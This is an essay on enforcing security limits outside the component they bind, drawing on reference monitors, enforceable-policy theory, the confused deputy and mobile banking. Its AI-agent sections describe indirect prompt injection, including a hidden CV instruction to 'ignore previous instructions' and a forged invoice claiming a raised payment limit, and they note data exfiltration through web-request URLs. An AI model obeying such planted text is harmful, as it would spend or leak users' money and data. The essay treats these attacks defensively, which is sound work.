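# Enforcing limits outside the component they bind: from mobile banking apps to AI agents

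## Why a controlled component should not enforce its own limits

An old principle of computer security is that a component should not enforce the limits on its own behaviour. Designers of time-sharing computers, which ran many customers' programs side by side, needed this principle because they could hardly rely on each customer's program to stay out of everyone else's files. The same principle now applies to banking apps and to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act. The executing component is the program, app or agent that carries out actions, and the policy is the rule that defines which actions it may take. The enforcement point, where the system stops an action or lets it through, should be outside the executing component.

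### One limit in four places

Suppose a bank customer may transfer at most 1,000 euros a day, and a developer writes this limit into the banking app on the customer's phone. Before sending a payment, the app adds the amount to the day's total and shows an error message if the sum is too high. But anyone who controls the phone, whether the customer, a thief, or malicious software with sufficient rights, can alter this check or use a different program to send the bank the same kind of message the app would have sent. If the limit exists only in the app, the bank will carry out the transfer even when it exceeds the limit.

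Suppose the bank makes the comparison on its own server. When a request for 5,000 euros arrives, the server checks its own records and refuses it, whatever program produced it. Only someone who can change the bank's systems can then remove the limit, whether an administrator, a programmer who does so by mistake, or an intruder. To bypass it, someone would need another route to the account, such as an old interface for business customers that nobody remembered to connect to the check.

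The language model inside an agent produces text, and the software around it scans that text for tool calls. A tool call is a request to run a particular function with particular arguments, such as "pay" with a payee and an amount. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model as more text. The developer's instructions, the user's wishes and any emails or web pages the task involves all reach the model in the same form. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text that the agent will treat as an instruction into material it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security people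 call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

An agent that pays the customer's invoices might have its limit written as a sentence in its instructions, such as "Never transfer more than 1,000 euros a day." The developer can delete that sentence. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can try to persuade it to ignore the limit, perhaps by writing on an invoice that the bank has raised it to 10,000 euros. The agent may also exceed the limit by mistake if the model loses track of what it paid earlier that day.

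The developer could instead put the limit in the service that executes the agent's payments. This service receives each tool call, adds the amount to what it has already paid that day, and refuses any payment that would take the total over 1,000. Text in an invoice cannot change this total. Whoever administers the service can lift the limit, but the agent can bypass it only if it has another way to reach the bank, such as the customer's password. The service must keep the running total itself. If it took the total from the agent as an argument of the tool call, the agent would still be enforcing its own limit.

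### Takeover, error and common cause

One reason for the rule is that an attacker may take over the component. A check inside a program protects only while the program runs as its author wrote it, and after a takeover it no longer does. This can happen even when the app's developer, the customer and the agent are all blameless. A check can also be lost without an attacker. For example, a customer who installs a modified version of an app to remove its advertising may also lose the limit.

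Components also make mistakes, even when nobody intends harm. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) gives the example of an elevator. The machinery that schedules several cars and answers calls from many floors may be very complex, and complex machinery has faults. So an elevator also has a simple brake, whose only job is to stop the car if it exceeds a fixed speed, whatever else has gone wrong. Similarly, if an agent reads "950,00" on a German invoice as ninety-five thousand, the payment service can block the payment for exceeding a fixed limit.

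The remaining reason is less obvious. Why not have the component check its own work before it acts? Because whatever corrupted the action may have corrupted the check as well. The agent that misread the invoice will very likely consult the same misreading when it reviews the payment, and the agent that believed the limit had risen to 10,000 will find a payment of 8,000 well within bounds. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose an agent gets one payment in a hundred wrong, and a check misses one wrong payment in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, one payment in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If a single misreading causes both, the figure is one in a hundred, just as it would be with no check at all. (Moving the check elsewhere does not guarantee independence, either. A second language model that reads the same invoice may fall for the same sentence.)

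In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, still the standard statement of this field's design principles, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) make a related point, which they call separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Of these, only a breach of trust involves a disloyal keyholder.

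Checks inside a component are still useful. The limit in the banking app spares an honest customer a request that would be refused and tells him immediately what is wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss similar features, which many commercial systems of their day had. These features catch mistakes, so any breach that still occurs is probably deliberate. But Saltzer and Schroeder don't count preventing mistakes as security, because it doesn't stop a determined user.

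### What "outside" means

The mechanism that enforces a limit can be outside the component it binds and still be in the same computer, as the tutorial's first example of protection shows. Several programs share one processor and one memory, and the designer wants to confine each program to its own stretch of memory. Extra hardware between the processor and the memory checks every memory reference against a special register, the descriptor register, which holds the lowest address the current program may use and the length of its stretch. A reference outside that stretch fails.

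The check is external because the program it confines cannot load the register. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that if any running program could load it, there would be no protection, since a program could grant itself the whole memory. The processor therefore keeps one more bit of state, and the register accepts a new value only while that bit is on. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. Other programs can turn it on only through an instruction that in the same step transfers control to the supervisor, at an entry point its designers chose. A confined program can therefore get more memory only by requesting it from the supervisor.

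A limit is enforced outside a component when the component cannot alter or skip the enforcement. Even a remote server doesn't meet this definition if it accepts a message from the app that the limit has already been checked. A payment service can meet it while running on the agent's own computer, if the operating system prevents the agent from editing the service's files and from reaching the bank by another path.

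The test must also cover who can change the limits. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Answering this requires checking whether he is on the list of permitted users, whether he can change that list, whether he can change who may change it, and so on. An agent that cannot pay more than 1,000 euros but has a tool for adjusting account settings may be able to raise its limit with one call and pay 50,000 euros with the next.

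### Deciding on a limit and enforcing it

Choosing the limit of 1,000 euros is a different job from enforcing it, and an arrangement can fail even when enforcement is perfect. Lampson illustrates this with a traffic light. The policy is that cars should not collide, and the precise requirement for the light is that it must never show green to two conflicting streams of traffic at once. A light that stays red in every direction meets that requirement, but drivers will lose patience and start to ignore it, so the crossing will be no safer than before.

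Irvine makes the same point about the reference monitor in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*. A 1972 Air Force study gave that name to a check that covers every access, resists tampering by what it checks, and is small enough for people to verify. The concept is neutral about policy, so organisations have to work out which rules are appropriate. A payment service that reliably enforces a limit of 1,000 euros will enforce one of 100,000 just as reliably if someone types two extra zeros. But because the limit is separate from the code that enforces it, the bank or the customer can change the figure without touching the code, and an engineer can test the code without having an opinion on how much a household ought to spend.

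### The design principles and the trusted computing base

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle the primary underpinning of a protection system. The system must also have a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, and its designers should be suspicious of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The transfer limit can fail if two requests for 600 euros reach the payment service almost together. If the service looks up the day's total for both before it records either, it finds zero both times and pays 1,200 euros.

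Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it primarily as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error", a reason that again does not assume malice. It also means that when someone has misused a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. An agent that pays invoices, for example, needs permission to read invoices and request payments, but not to delete mail or raise its own limit.

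The other principles support these two. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses whatever no rule permits. A mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, and people complain, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Open design means that the system stays secure even when attackers know how it works. Least common mechanism means minimizing the machinery that all users share and depend on, and psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough that people use it correctly. Separation of privilege brings the total to eight. The two men offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and some can conflict. For example, a bank's server goes against least common mechanism because every customer shares it.

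The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for a limit to hold. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as all of a system's protection mechanisms in hardware, firmware and software. Lampson defines it by dependence, which is more useful here. In his definition, the base includes every component that has to work for the system to meet its specification, and everything those components depend on in turn. "Trusted" here means only that the system relies on a component, which may not be trustworthy.

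Each of the four places for the transfer limit gives a different base. With the limit in the app, the base includes the app, the phone's operating system and everything else with power over the phone. With the limit on the server, the base no longer includes the phone, but it still includes the bank's machines and administrators. With the limit in the agent's instructions, the base includes the whole language model, and nobody can check in advance how the model will respond to an arbitrary invoice. With the limit in the payment service, an addition and a comparison replace the model, along with whatever keeps the agent from interfering with them. Moving a check outside the component therefore still requires trust, but in something that people have a better chance of getting right. *Practical Principles for Computer Security* gives this reason for separating the guard from the object it protects,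 since a separate guard can stay simple. The object must still do its own work properly, because a payment service can check the limit correctly and then send the money twice.

### The confused deputy

An outside check on every access can still allow a harmful one. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics about its use in a file in its home directory, so the operators had given it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence for the directory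 and allowed the write, destroying the billing information.

Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who licensed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. It therefore used the operators' authority to carry out the customer's request. Nothing had bypassed the operating system's check, nobody had tampered with the compiler, and Hardy does not say that the customer meant harm.

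The obvious fixes did not satisfy Hardy. The compiler could refuse to write any output file in its home directory, but some people had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and proves the holder's right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a file name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket to give. Hardy's company built a system on this idea, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but his explanation of the problem does not depend on whether capabilities are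 the right solution.

David C applies the diagnosis to language models, and argues that the problem is worse for them than for the compiler. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind it executes the text as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the data separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. They can't enforce that separation in a language model, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, whether instructions or data. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. He hedges because he is arguing from how the models work, but a designer who counts on a complete remedy takes on a risk that an outside limit would have capped.

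David C advises using safeguards that contain no language model to constrain what the system can do, and assuming that an attacker who gets text in front of the agent can use its tools directly. A forged invoice for 900 euros can still succeed against the agent that pays invoices, because the agent is allowed to request the payment and the amount is within the service's limit of 1,000 euros a day. The forger cannot get more than that limit. If even that is too much to lose, he concludes that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

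## What makes an outside check binding, and what it can enforce

The 1972 Air Force study that introduced the reference monitor set three requirements for an outside check to be binding. Since 2000, computer scientists have proved that even a check that meets all three can enforce only certain kinds of rules.

### The three requirements

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had no machine it could trust for this, so it paid for separate computers or cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the findings of a panel of specialists, concluded that no commercial computer could do the job and that the unsolved problem was the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs. Locked doors and encrypted lines keep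 strangers out but do not stop someone who already has access. The designers of commercial systems had not planned for malicious users because they assumed that any violation would be an accident.

The panel therefore wanted the defence at the point where the machine runs programs. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, must run on every attempt, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

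If a program can tamper with the mechanism that checks it, the mechanism's approval guarantees nothing. Suppose a service limits an agent to spending 1,000 euros a day but keeps the running total in a file the agent can edit. An attacker who has taken over the agent can reset the total to zero after each payment. The service still adds and compares correctly, but it will pay out any sum in instalments of up to 1,000 euros.

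The system must invoke the check every time. Anderson points out that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Suppose the bank doesn't apply the daily limit to a nightly program that pays standing orders. Someone must then make sure that the agent can't alter that program or add a standing order of its own, and must verify the program as carefully as the check it bypasses.

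Unless the mechanism is small, nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements. The panel had little faith in the alternative, which was to hire skilled attackers, or "tiger teams", to try to break in. Every team the panel knew of had succeeded, but a failed attack would have shown little, since the result depends on who is on the team. Repairing the holes a team finds also gives no assurance that there are no others. The panel wanted a proof that the design was secure, followed by a demonstration that the finished system matched the design, which people can do for a small mechanism.

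The concept also assumes, according to Anderson, that every user is correctly identified, machines and terminals are physically protected, communications are protected and the hardware works. If a thief has a customer's password, even a flawless reference monitor will let the thief do everything the customer is allowed to do.

### The GCOS III supervisor

The panel's own example was the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware had a bounds register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much like the descriptor register that Saltzer and Schroeder describe. So far this is a reference monitor of a kind. But to read input or write output, a program had to call the supervisor, the privileged part of GCOS III. While doing this work, the supervisor was in effect an extension of the user's program, and most of it ran in a state in which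 the hardware suspended the bounds check.

Suppose a program asks the supervisor to copy a record from disk to a memory address in another user's area. The supervisor can write there even though the program can't. Unless the supervisor's own code checks the address, the record will overwrite the other user's data there, and the system will have broken the rule that it must always invoke the check.

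If the supervisor counts as part of the checking mechanism because it examines such requests itself, it has to be small enough to verify. With its supporting software, GCOS III ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A reviewer who got through a hundred a day would need eight to twelve years. Even then, a review that took instructions mostly one by one could miss the many faults that lie in how distant parts of a system affect each other. The panel also thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that the system could be tampered with. It had similar criticisms of every other commercial system.

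Anderson did see a way to use such a machine. If users can only query a database through a query program, and cannot write programs of their own, the query program can contain the check. Users then have no means to attack the large operating system underneath, but someone who helps to build or maintain it could still plant a hidden way in, so all those people have to be reliable. An agent that can only make tool calls is like the query user, while an agent that can write and run its own code is like the programmer on GCOS III.

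The panel proposed that a machine open to programmers have all its security functions gathered into a small "security kernel", which cleared staff would write in a secure environment. A compiler could still insert a backdoor while translating the kernel, so the panel wanted the builders either to certify the compiler or to verify its output independently.

### A check inserted into the program itself

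The three requirements do not specify where the mechanism sits, so an inlined reference monitor can put the check inside the program it limits. In *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) built two tools that modify a program's object code, the form the machine executes, before the program runs. One was for Intel's x86 processors and the other for the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs.

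The tool inserts code before the program's instructions. When the program reaches an instruction that matters to the policy, the inserted code uses its record of earlier steps to check whether the policy allows the next one, then either records that step or halts the program. The record is stored in new variables that only the inserted code can reach. Checking before every instruction would make the program very slow, so the tool analyses the program and removes the checks the policy doesn't need. For example, a rule against dividing by zero needs no check before an addition.

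Such a check counts as outside the program if the program can neither alter nor skip it, which depends on the tool. The tool must protect the inserted code and the new variables from the rest of the program, and it must find every instruction that needs a check. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper's *A Language-Based Approach to Security* presents the modest size of the trusted computing base as an advantage of such methods, but that base includes the tool, which can be wrong. The x86 version of SASI assumed that the stack pointer, a register that marks where a program keeps its temporary data, always points into memory the program may use. A program can make this assumption false by reserving unused buffers until the pointer is next to a forbidden address. An ordinary function call then overwrites that address, and the inserted checks do not prevent this.

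Finding every relevant instruction is also hard. In an object-oriented language, the same call instruction may run different code depending on the object it is called on at run time, so the instruction alone does not always show whether the policy applies. Vanoverberghe and Piessens's *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* therefore treats complete mediation as a problem that the designer of such a tool has to solve.

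Proof-carrying code removes the need to trust the tool that inserts the checks. A program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (2010) applies this to inlined monitors. The developer, who knows the program best, inserts the checks in whatever way suits it, perhaps for speed in one place and compactness in another. If the checks are inserted incorrectly, there should be no valid proof to send. The recipient still has to trust the proof checker and the machine that runs it, but not the developer.

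Inlining need not slow a program much. Under an access rule called stack inspection, Java checks the chain of callers behind a request before granting it. Erlingsson and Schneider (2000), in *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection*, wrote two inlined versions of the rule, one of which was competitive in speed with the version built into the Java virtual machine.

A check inlined into a Java program can bind, but only if somebody makes sure that the machine runs the edited program and no other. A company that runs strangers' code on its own server can do this. A bank can't do it on a customer's phone, so a transfer limit inside a banking app doesn't bind.

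### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

If a check meets all three requirements, the next question is which rules it can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) answered this precisely for a large class of mechanisms. These mechanisms watch a program's steps as they occur and halt the program when the next step would violate the policy. The class includes operating-system kernels, firewalls and reference monitors. It excludes compilers and theorem provers, which can learn about all of a program's possible runs by examining its text. It also excludes tools that modify the program, although an inlined monitor can enforce any policy that a monitor in the class can.

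Schneider represents a run, or execution, as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, which may be single machine instructions or larger operations such as payments. He represents a program as the set of all runs it could produce. He defines a policy as a predicate on sets of runs, meaning a test that is true or false of a whole set at once. A program satisfies a policy P if P is true of the program's set of runs. The definition is deliberately broad, because a narrower one might have excluded in advance the policies that monitors can't enforce. He then derives three conditions from what a monitor can observe and do.

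A monitor sees only the current run, so it can enforce a policy P only if P requires every run to pass a test p that applies to single runs. Formally, P(S) is true exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in the set S. The limit of 1,000 euros a day has this form, since each run either exceeds the limit or does not. A policy requiring a program to pick evenly spread cryptographic keys over all its runs does not have this form, because evenness is a property of the whole collection of keys and cannot be judged from a single key.

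A monitor also cannot base its decision on steps the program has not yet taken. Even if later steps would repair a violation, the program might stop before taking them, so the monitor must prevent the violation. The test p must therefore be prefix-closed, meaning that if p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. A rule that each debit must have a matching credit fails this condition, because a run that stops after the debit violates the rule, while the same run with the credit added obeys it.

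Finally, a monitor can reject a run only by halting it at some particular step, so every violation must show after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, there must be a number i such that p is already false for the first i steps of σ. The rule that a program must eventually finish does not meet this condition. A program that runs forever breaks the rule, but no finite number of steps rules out its finishing later, so the monitor can never detect the violation.

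Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. Every forbidden run breaks the rule within finitely many steps, and nothing that follows can make the run acceptable. Schneider concludes that if the runs a policy allows do not form a safety property, no monitor that only watches and halts can enforce exactly that policy. Some safety properties cannot be enforced this way either, because the monitor may lack the power to prevent the step that does the damage.

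The proof does not depend on how sophisticated or fast the monitor is, so better engineering within this class cannot overcome the limit. A designer can avoid it by using a mechanism outside the class, such as one that analyses the program before it runs. Schneider left open how much such mechanisms would add.

The theorem is also useful in practice because policies of this kind combine easily. When several monitors watch the same program, each run has to satisfy all of their rules. Designers can therefore build a complicated policy from simple parts and enforce each part where the information it needs is available. For example, a payment service can enforce the spending limit while the operating system enforces the rules about files, and neither needs the other's information.

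### No Send after FileRead

Schneider specifies enforceable policies with what he calls security automata. A security automaton is a set of states and rules for moving between them as steps arrive. If no rule covers the next step, the monitor halts the program. His simplest example stops a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", where a FileRead step moves it to "file read" and any other step, including a Send, leaves it where it is. In "file read", every step except a Send leaves the state unchanged. No rule covers a Send in that state, so the monitor halts the program if it tries one.

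Take a program whose steps are Send, FileRead, Compute, FileRead. The monitor allows the Send because the automaton is in its starting state, and the automaton stays there. The first FileRead moves the automaton to the "file read" state. That state has rules for both Compute and FileRead, so the monitor allows the remaining two steps and the program runs to its end.

In the sequence FileRead, Compute, Send, the FileRead changes the automaton's state and the Compute does not. When the program is about to execute the Send, the automaton has no transition for it, so the monitor halts the program before the message goes out. The same Send was acceptable in the earlier run, but it is a violation here because the program has already read a file. Rules for an agent's tool calls can depend on earlier calls in the same way. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs to store only whether the program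 has read a file. The daily spending limit needs a little more memory, because its state is the total so far.

Whether this automaton protects anything depends on what counts as a Send. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others hidden, and that the policy's author has to find them all. For example, an agent can send a file's text by requesting a web page whose address contains that text. If the policy covers only mail, the monitor will allow the request and the text will get out, even though the monitor has enforced the policy correctly.

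In Schneider's account, the requirements of 1972 reappear as conditions for a working simulation of the automaton. The monitor has to receive every relevant step, and the program must not be able to write to the variables that hold the automaton's state. Meeting these conditions can take a lot of computation. If the rule concerns every change in a program's memory, the monitor has to act at each machine instruction. Checking file access takes much less computation, because a program has to call the operating system to use a file anyway, and the check can run during that call. Designers can save more time by reporting only the steps that change the automaton's state, but a filter then has to select those steps, and a program that corrupts the filter can disable the monitor without altering the monitor itself.

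### Information flow and availability

People often want a rule that secrets must not leak, but this rule is not a safety property because a monitor cannot judge each run separately. Suppose a secret can be either 0 or 1, and in one run it is 0. A program reads the secret and then sends the message 0. The message reveals nothing if the program always sends 0, but it reveals the secret if the program sends whatever it read. Both programs take the same two steps in this run, so the monitor cannot tell them apart. That would require knowing what the program would have sent if the secret had been 1, which is a fact about a different run.

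A monitor that halts runs can even create a leak. Suppose a program reads a one-bit secret and then sends 0 or 1 at random, so the message reveals nothing about it. If a monitor halts every run in which the message would differ from the secret, every message sent is a copy of the secret. Halting runs never violates a safety property, because removing runs cannot add a bad one, but it can cause a leak because information flow depends on which runs remain possible.

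A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one, such as "No Send after FileRead". A program that sends nothing after reading a file cannot put the file's contents into a message. According to Schneider, all mechanisms of this class that people describe as preventing information flow work this way. They also halt harmless runs. A program that reads its user's language preference from a file and then sends a request for the weather forecast breaks the rule, although it reveals nothing secret. In the extreme case, a rule that allows no runs at all would prevent every leak. Labels that record where data came from allow a more precise rule, but a monitor that relies on them is still enforcing a substitute for the desired one.

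Availability is difficult to enforce for a different reason. Suppose the rule is that nobody should wait forever for a resource such as a printer. No finite run violates this rule, because the printer may still become free however long someone has waited. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a customer has paid, an automaton can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service. But if the program takes the money and then stops, it has taken no forbidden step, and the monitor can't make it continue.

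### Monitors that hold actions back

Monitors in practical use do more than halt programs. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker asked what monitors can achieve if they may also change the sequence of actions. Their model, the edit automaton, can suppress an action, so that it has no effect outside the program, or insert one on the program's behalf. They call it sound if the actions that come out always obey the policy, and transparent if a run that already obeyed the policy comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that suppressed every action would count as a success whenever the policy allows doing nothing.

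Under the rule that each debit must have a matching credit, a monitor that can only halt has to stop every transfer at the debit, because the credit might never come. An edit automaton suppresses the debit and lets the program continue as though the debit had gone through. When the credit arrives, the automaton inserts both. If the program debits 50 euros, credits 50 euros, debits 30 euros and then crashes, only the complete transfer of 50 euros reaches the outside world. Database systems have long used the same method to ensure that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

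Ligatti and his co-authors call the rules that this method can enforce infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the run so far is valid. An endless series of complete transfers qualifies because the run is valid after each transfer, and the monitor can then release the actions it has held. They prove that edit automata can enforce every rule of this kind if doing nothing is valid and an algorithm can tell whether a finite run is valid. These rules include every safety property that meets those two conditions, and some rules that no halting monitor can enforce.

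One example is the rule that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. No finite run breaks this rule irreparably, because the program can still perform the audit later. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding back all of the program's actions until it performs the audit. This doesn't make the audit happen, but if the program never performs one, none of its actions takes effect, so the rule still holds.

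The method fails if a program never reaches a valid point. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens files 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and continues this way forever. The program obeys the rule because it eventually closes every file, but some file is always open. A monitor that waits until no file is open would therefore hold the program back forever.

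Schneider had written that letting a monitor also notify the program of an error, so that the program could try another step, would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. The two results are compatible because an edit automaton gains its power by letting the program continue as if an action had taken effect when it has not.

The monitor's reliance on pretending that an action has happened is also its main weakness. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and see how the program handles the reply before deciding whether to send it, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Delaying an action can also change its meaning, as with an order to buy shares at the current price. And a monitor can't insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. Agents run into the same problem as the email example constantly, because the model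 uses the result of each tool call to produce the next one. A monitor could hold back a file deletion and report success, but it could not supply the results of a search it had held back.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues objected that it remained unclear how an edit automaton and a program would interact in general. They preferred a later model by Ligatti and Reddy, in which the monitor receives requests from the program, may consult the underlying system, and returns results. This model is closer to how a payment service or a tool server works.

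### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

A deadline seems to solve the problem of availability. If nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource, then a wait of eleven seconds is a definite bad thing, and the rule is a safety property. But Schneider observed that no monitor of the watching and halting kind can enforce it. The step that breaks the rule is the passing of another second, and halting the program does not halt time. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, it becomes enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps. (The person who wanted the resource may find little comfort in this.)

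Basin and colleagues built the distinction into the theory by dividing actions into those that a monitor can control and those that it can only observe. Clock ticks and hardware failures can only be observed. For most monitors, the same is true of administrative actions such as giving a user new permissions. The monitor can take account of these actions but cannot prevent them.

They illustrate the difference with two rules about time. One forbids anyone to log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can enforce the rule by blocking any login attempted too early. The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request, as long as the system keeps running. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the delivery may still come in time, so the rule hasn't been violated yet. The fourth tick completes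 the violation, and the monitor can only record it.

Their theorem gives conditions under which a monitor exists, whereas Schneider's only gave conditions under which none does. First, every forbidden run must have a beginning after which no continuation can obey the policy, and the monitor must be able to control the last step of that beginning. Second, an algorithm must be able to tell whether a finite run is the start of some run that obeys the policy. Third, a system that has not yet done anything must count as obeying the policy. A monitor that stops every forbidden run and no permitted one exists if and only if all three conditions hold.

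The same written rule can therefore be enforceable in one system and not in another. Basin and colleagues consider the rule that after a failure a system must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it does anything else. Suppose a system takes two actions, fails, undoes the second action, and then fails again. The second failure breaks the rule because the system has not yet undone the first action. A monitor could enforce the rule if it could block failures, but failures usually can't be blocked, and in that case no monitor can enforce it.

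If a finite-state automaton (one with a fixed number of states) describes a policy, an algorithm can determine whether the policy is enforceable and, if it is, construct the monitor. In the worst case this takes a great deal of computing, and even more if the policy is a formula with time limits. Basin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine enforceability in every case for policies that need an unlimited stack as memory.

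In their basic model the monitor terminates the system, but they also describe a version in which the system requests permission before each controllable action and tries something else if the monitor refuses. Access control in large organisations often works this way, and the software that executes an agent's tool calls can too. A refusal then blocks one action without ending the agent's whole task.

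The distinction also matters for the spending limit. Suppose the payment service has paid 600 euros for the agent today, and the customer then spends 500 euros in a shop with a bank card. If the customer's total spending must stay within 1,000 euros a day, the service cannot prevent this violation, because it receives notice of the card payment only afterwards. It can enforce a narrower rule, that it will make no payment itself that brings the known total above 1,000 euros. To enforce the wider rule, the check has to be at the bank, which card payments also pass through before they take effect.

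## Mobile banking: checks in the app and decisions on the bank's server

A mobile banking app runs on a device that the bank doesn't own. The customer may have removed the phone's built-in protections (called rooting on Android and jailbreaking on iPhone), and malware may read the screen or press buttons in the customer's place. Nothing in an ordinary message to the server proves that it came from the genuine app. The bank therefore has to treat its own app as untrusted software, even if it fully trusts the customer.

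### One transfer from tap to booking

Suppose a customer wants to send her landlord 600 euros. When she logged in, the server gave the app a session token, a long random string that identifies her session. She types the landlord's account number and the amount, and taps "send". The app puts the token, the account to debit, the payee, the amount and a request number into a message and sends it over an encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing the message in transit, but the program that writes the message can still put anything in it.

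The server has to establish who is asking. It looks up the token in its own records and finds that the token belongs to this customer and has not expired. If the message also contains a customer number, the server should ignore that number, because the sender could have written any number.

The server must then check that the account named in the message belongs to the customer. The message can name any account at the bank, so if the server debits the account without this check, one customer can spend another's money. A programmer may easily overlook the check because the app shows customers only their own accounts.

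To check the daily limit, the server adds the amount to the day's total in its own records. It also has to check that the amount is positive. The app's keypad may have no minus sign, but a message can still contain minus 600, and a server that subtracts the amount from the balance without checking it would add 600 euros to the account.

The server also checks whether the payee's account number is valid, whether the bank is allowed to send money there, and whether this customer has paid that account before. Many banks ask for more proof when the payee is new. The list of familiar payees has to be on the server, because if the app kept the list and marked payments as going to a familiar payee, anyone who controlled the app could avoid the extra proof.

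Finally, the server must recognise a replay, which is a second copy of a request it has already carried out. If the customer's train enters a tunnel just after she taps "send", the app never receives the answer and sends the request again. The server should remember the request number and return the earlier result instead of paying the landlord twice. This record also prevents a second payment if someone captures the message and resends it. If a program makes up a new request number, the server treats the message as a new request, which must pass all the other checks, including any transaction code the bank requires.

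The message thus supplies what the customer wants, and the server takes from its own records everything that determines whether she may have it.

### Two transfers of 600 euros at once

The daily limit of 1,000 euros can still fail because the server handles thousands of requests in parallel. It fails if two requests for 600 euros arrive almost together and the server checks both before it books either. The requests have different numbers, so neither is a replay.

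| Step | First request | Second request | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Finds 600 within the limit, pays, records 600 | | 600 |
| 4 | | Finds 600 within the limit, pays, records 600 | 600 |

The bank has paid 1,200 euros, but the record shows only 600, because each request added its own amount to the zero it had read. A further transfer of 400 euros would pass the check and bring the day's spending to 1,600 euros.

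The remedy is to make the check and the booking one indivisible step. The database can lock the customer's total while it handles the first request. The second request waits, then reads 600, and fails because 1,200 exceeds the limit. Alternatively, the server can send the database a single instruction to add 600 to the total only if the total is at most 400. The database carries out such instructions on the same record one at a time, so only one of the two can succeed.

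The server has to update the daily total in the same step as the payment. If it pays and then crashes before updating the total, the customer can exceed the limit by that amount for the rest of the day. If it updates the total and then fails to pay, the customer loses allowance for a transfer that never happened. Both requests must also go through the same lock. A large bank runs many copies of its server program, and a lock inside one copy does not affect requests handled by another.

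The same mistake can also occur over several hours. A customer might enter two transfers in the morning, each within the limit but together over it, and confirm both in the evening. If the server checks the limit only when she enters them, both go through. The server can check at entry to give her early notice, but it has to check again at booking to enforce the limit.

### Client-side enforcement of server-side security

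Programmers leave such decisions to the app often enough that MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, lists the mistake in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-602*, covers client-side enforcement of server-side security. This weakness occurs when a server relies on the client (the program on the user's side, such as a banking app) to carry out a mechanism that is supposed to protect the server.

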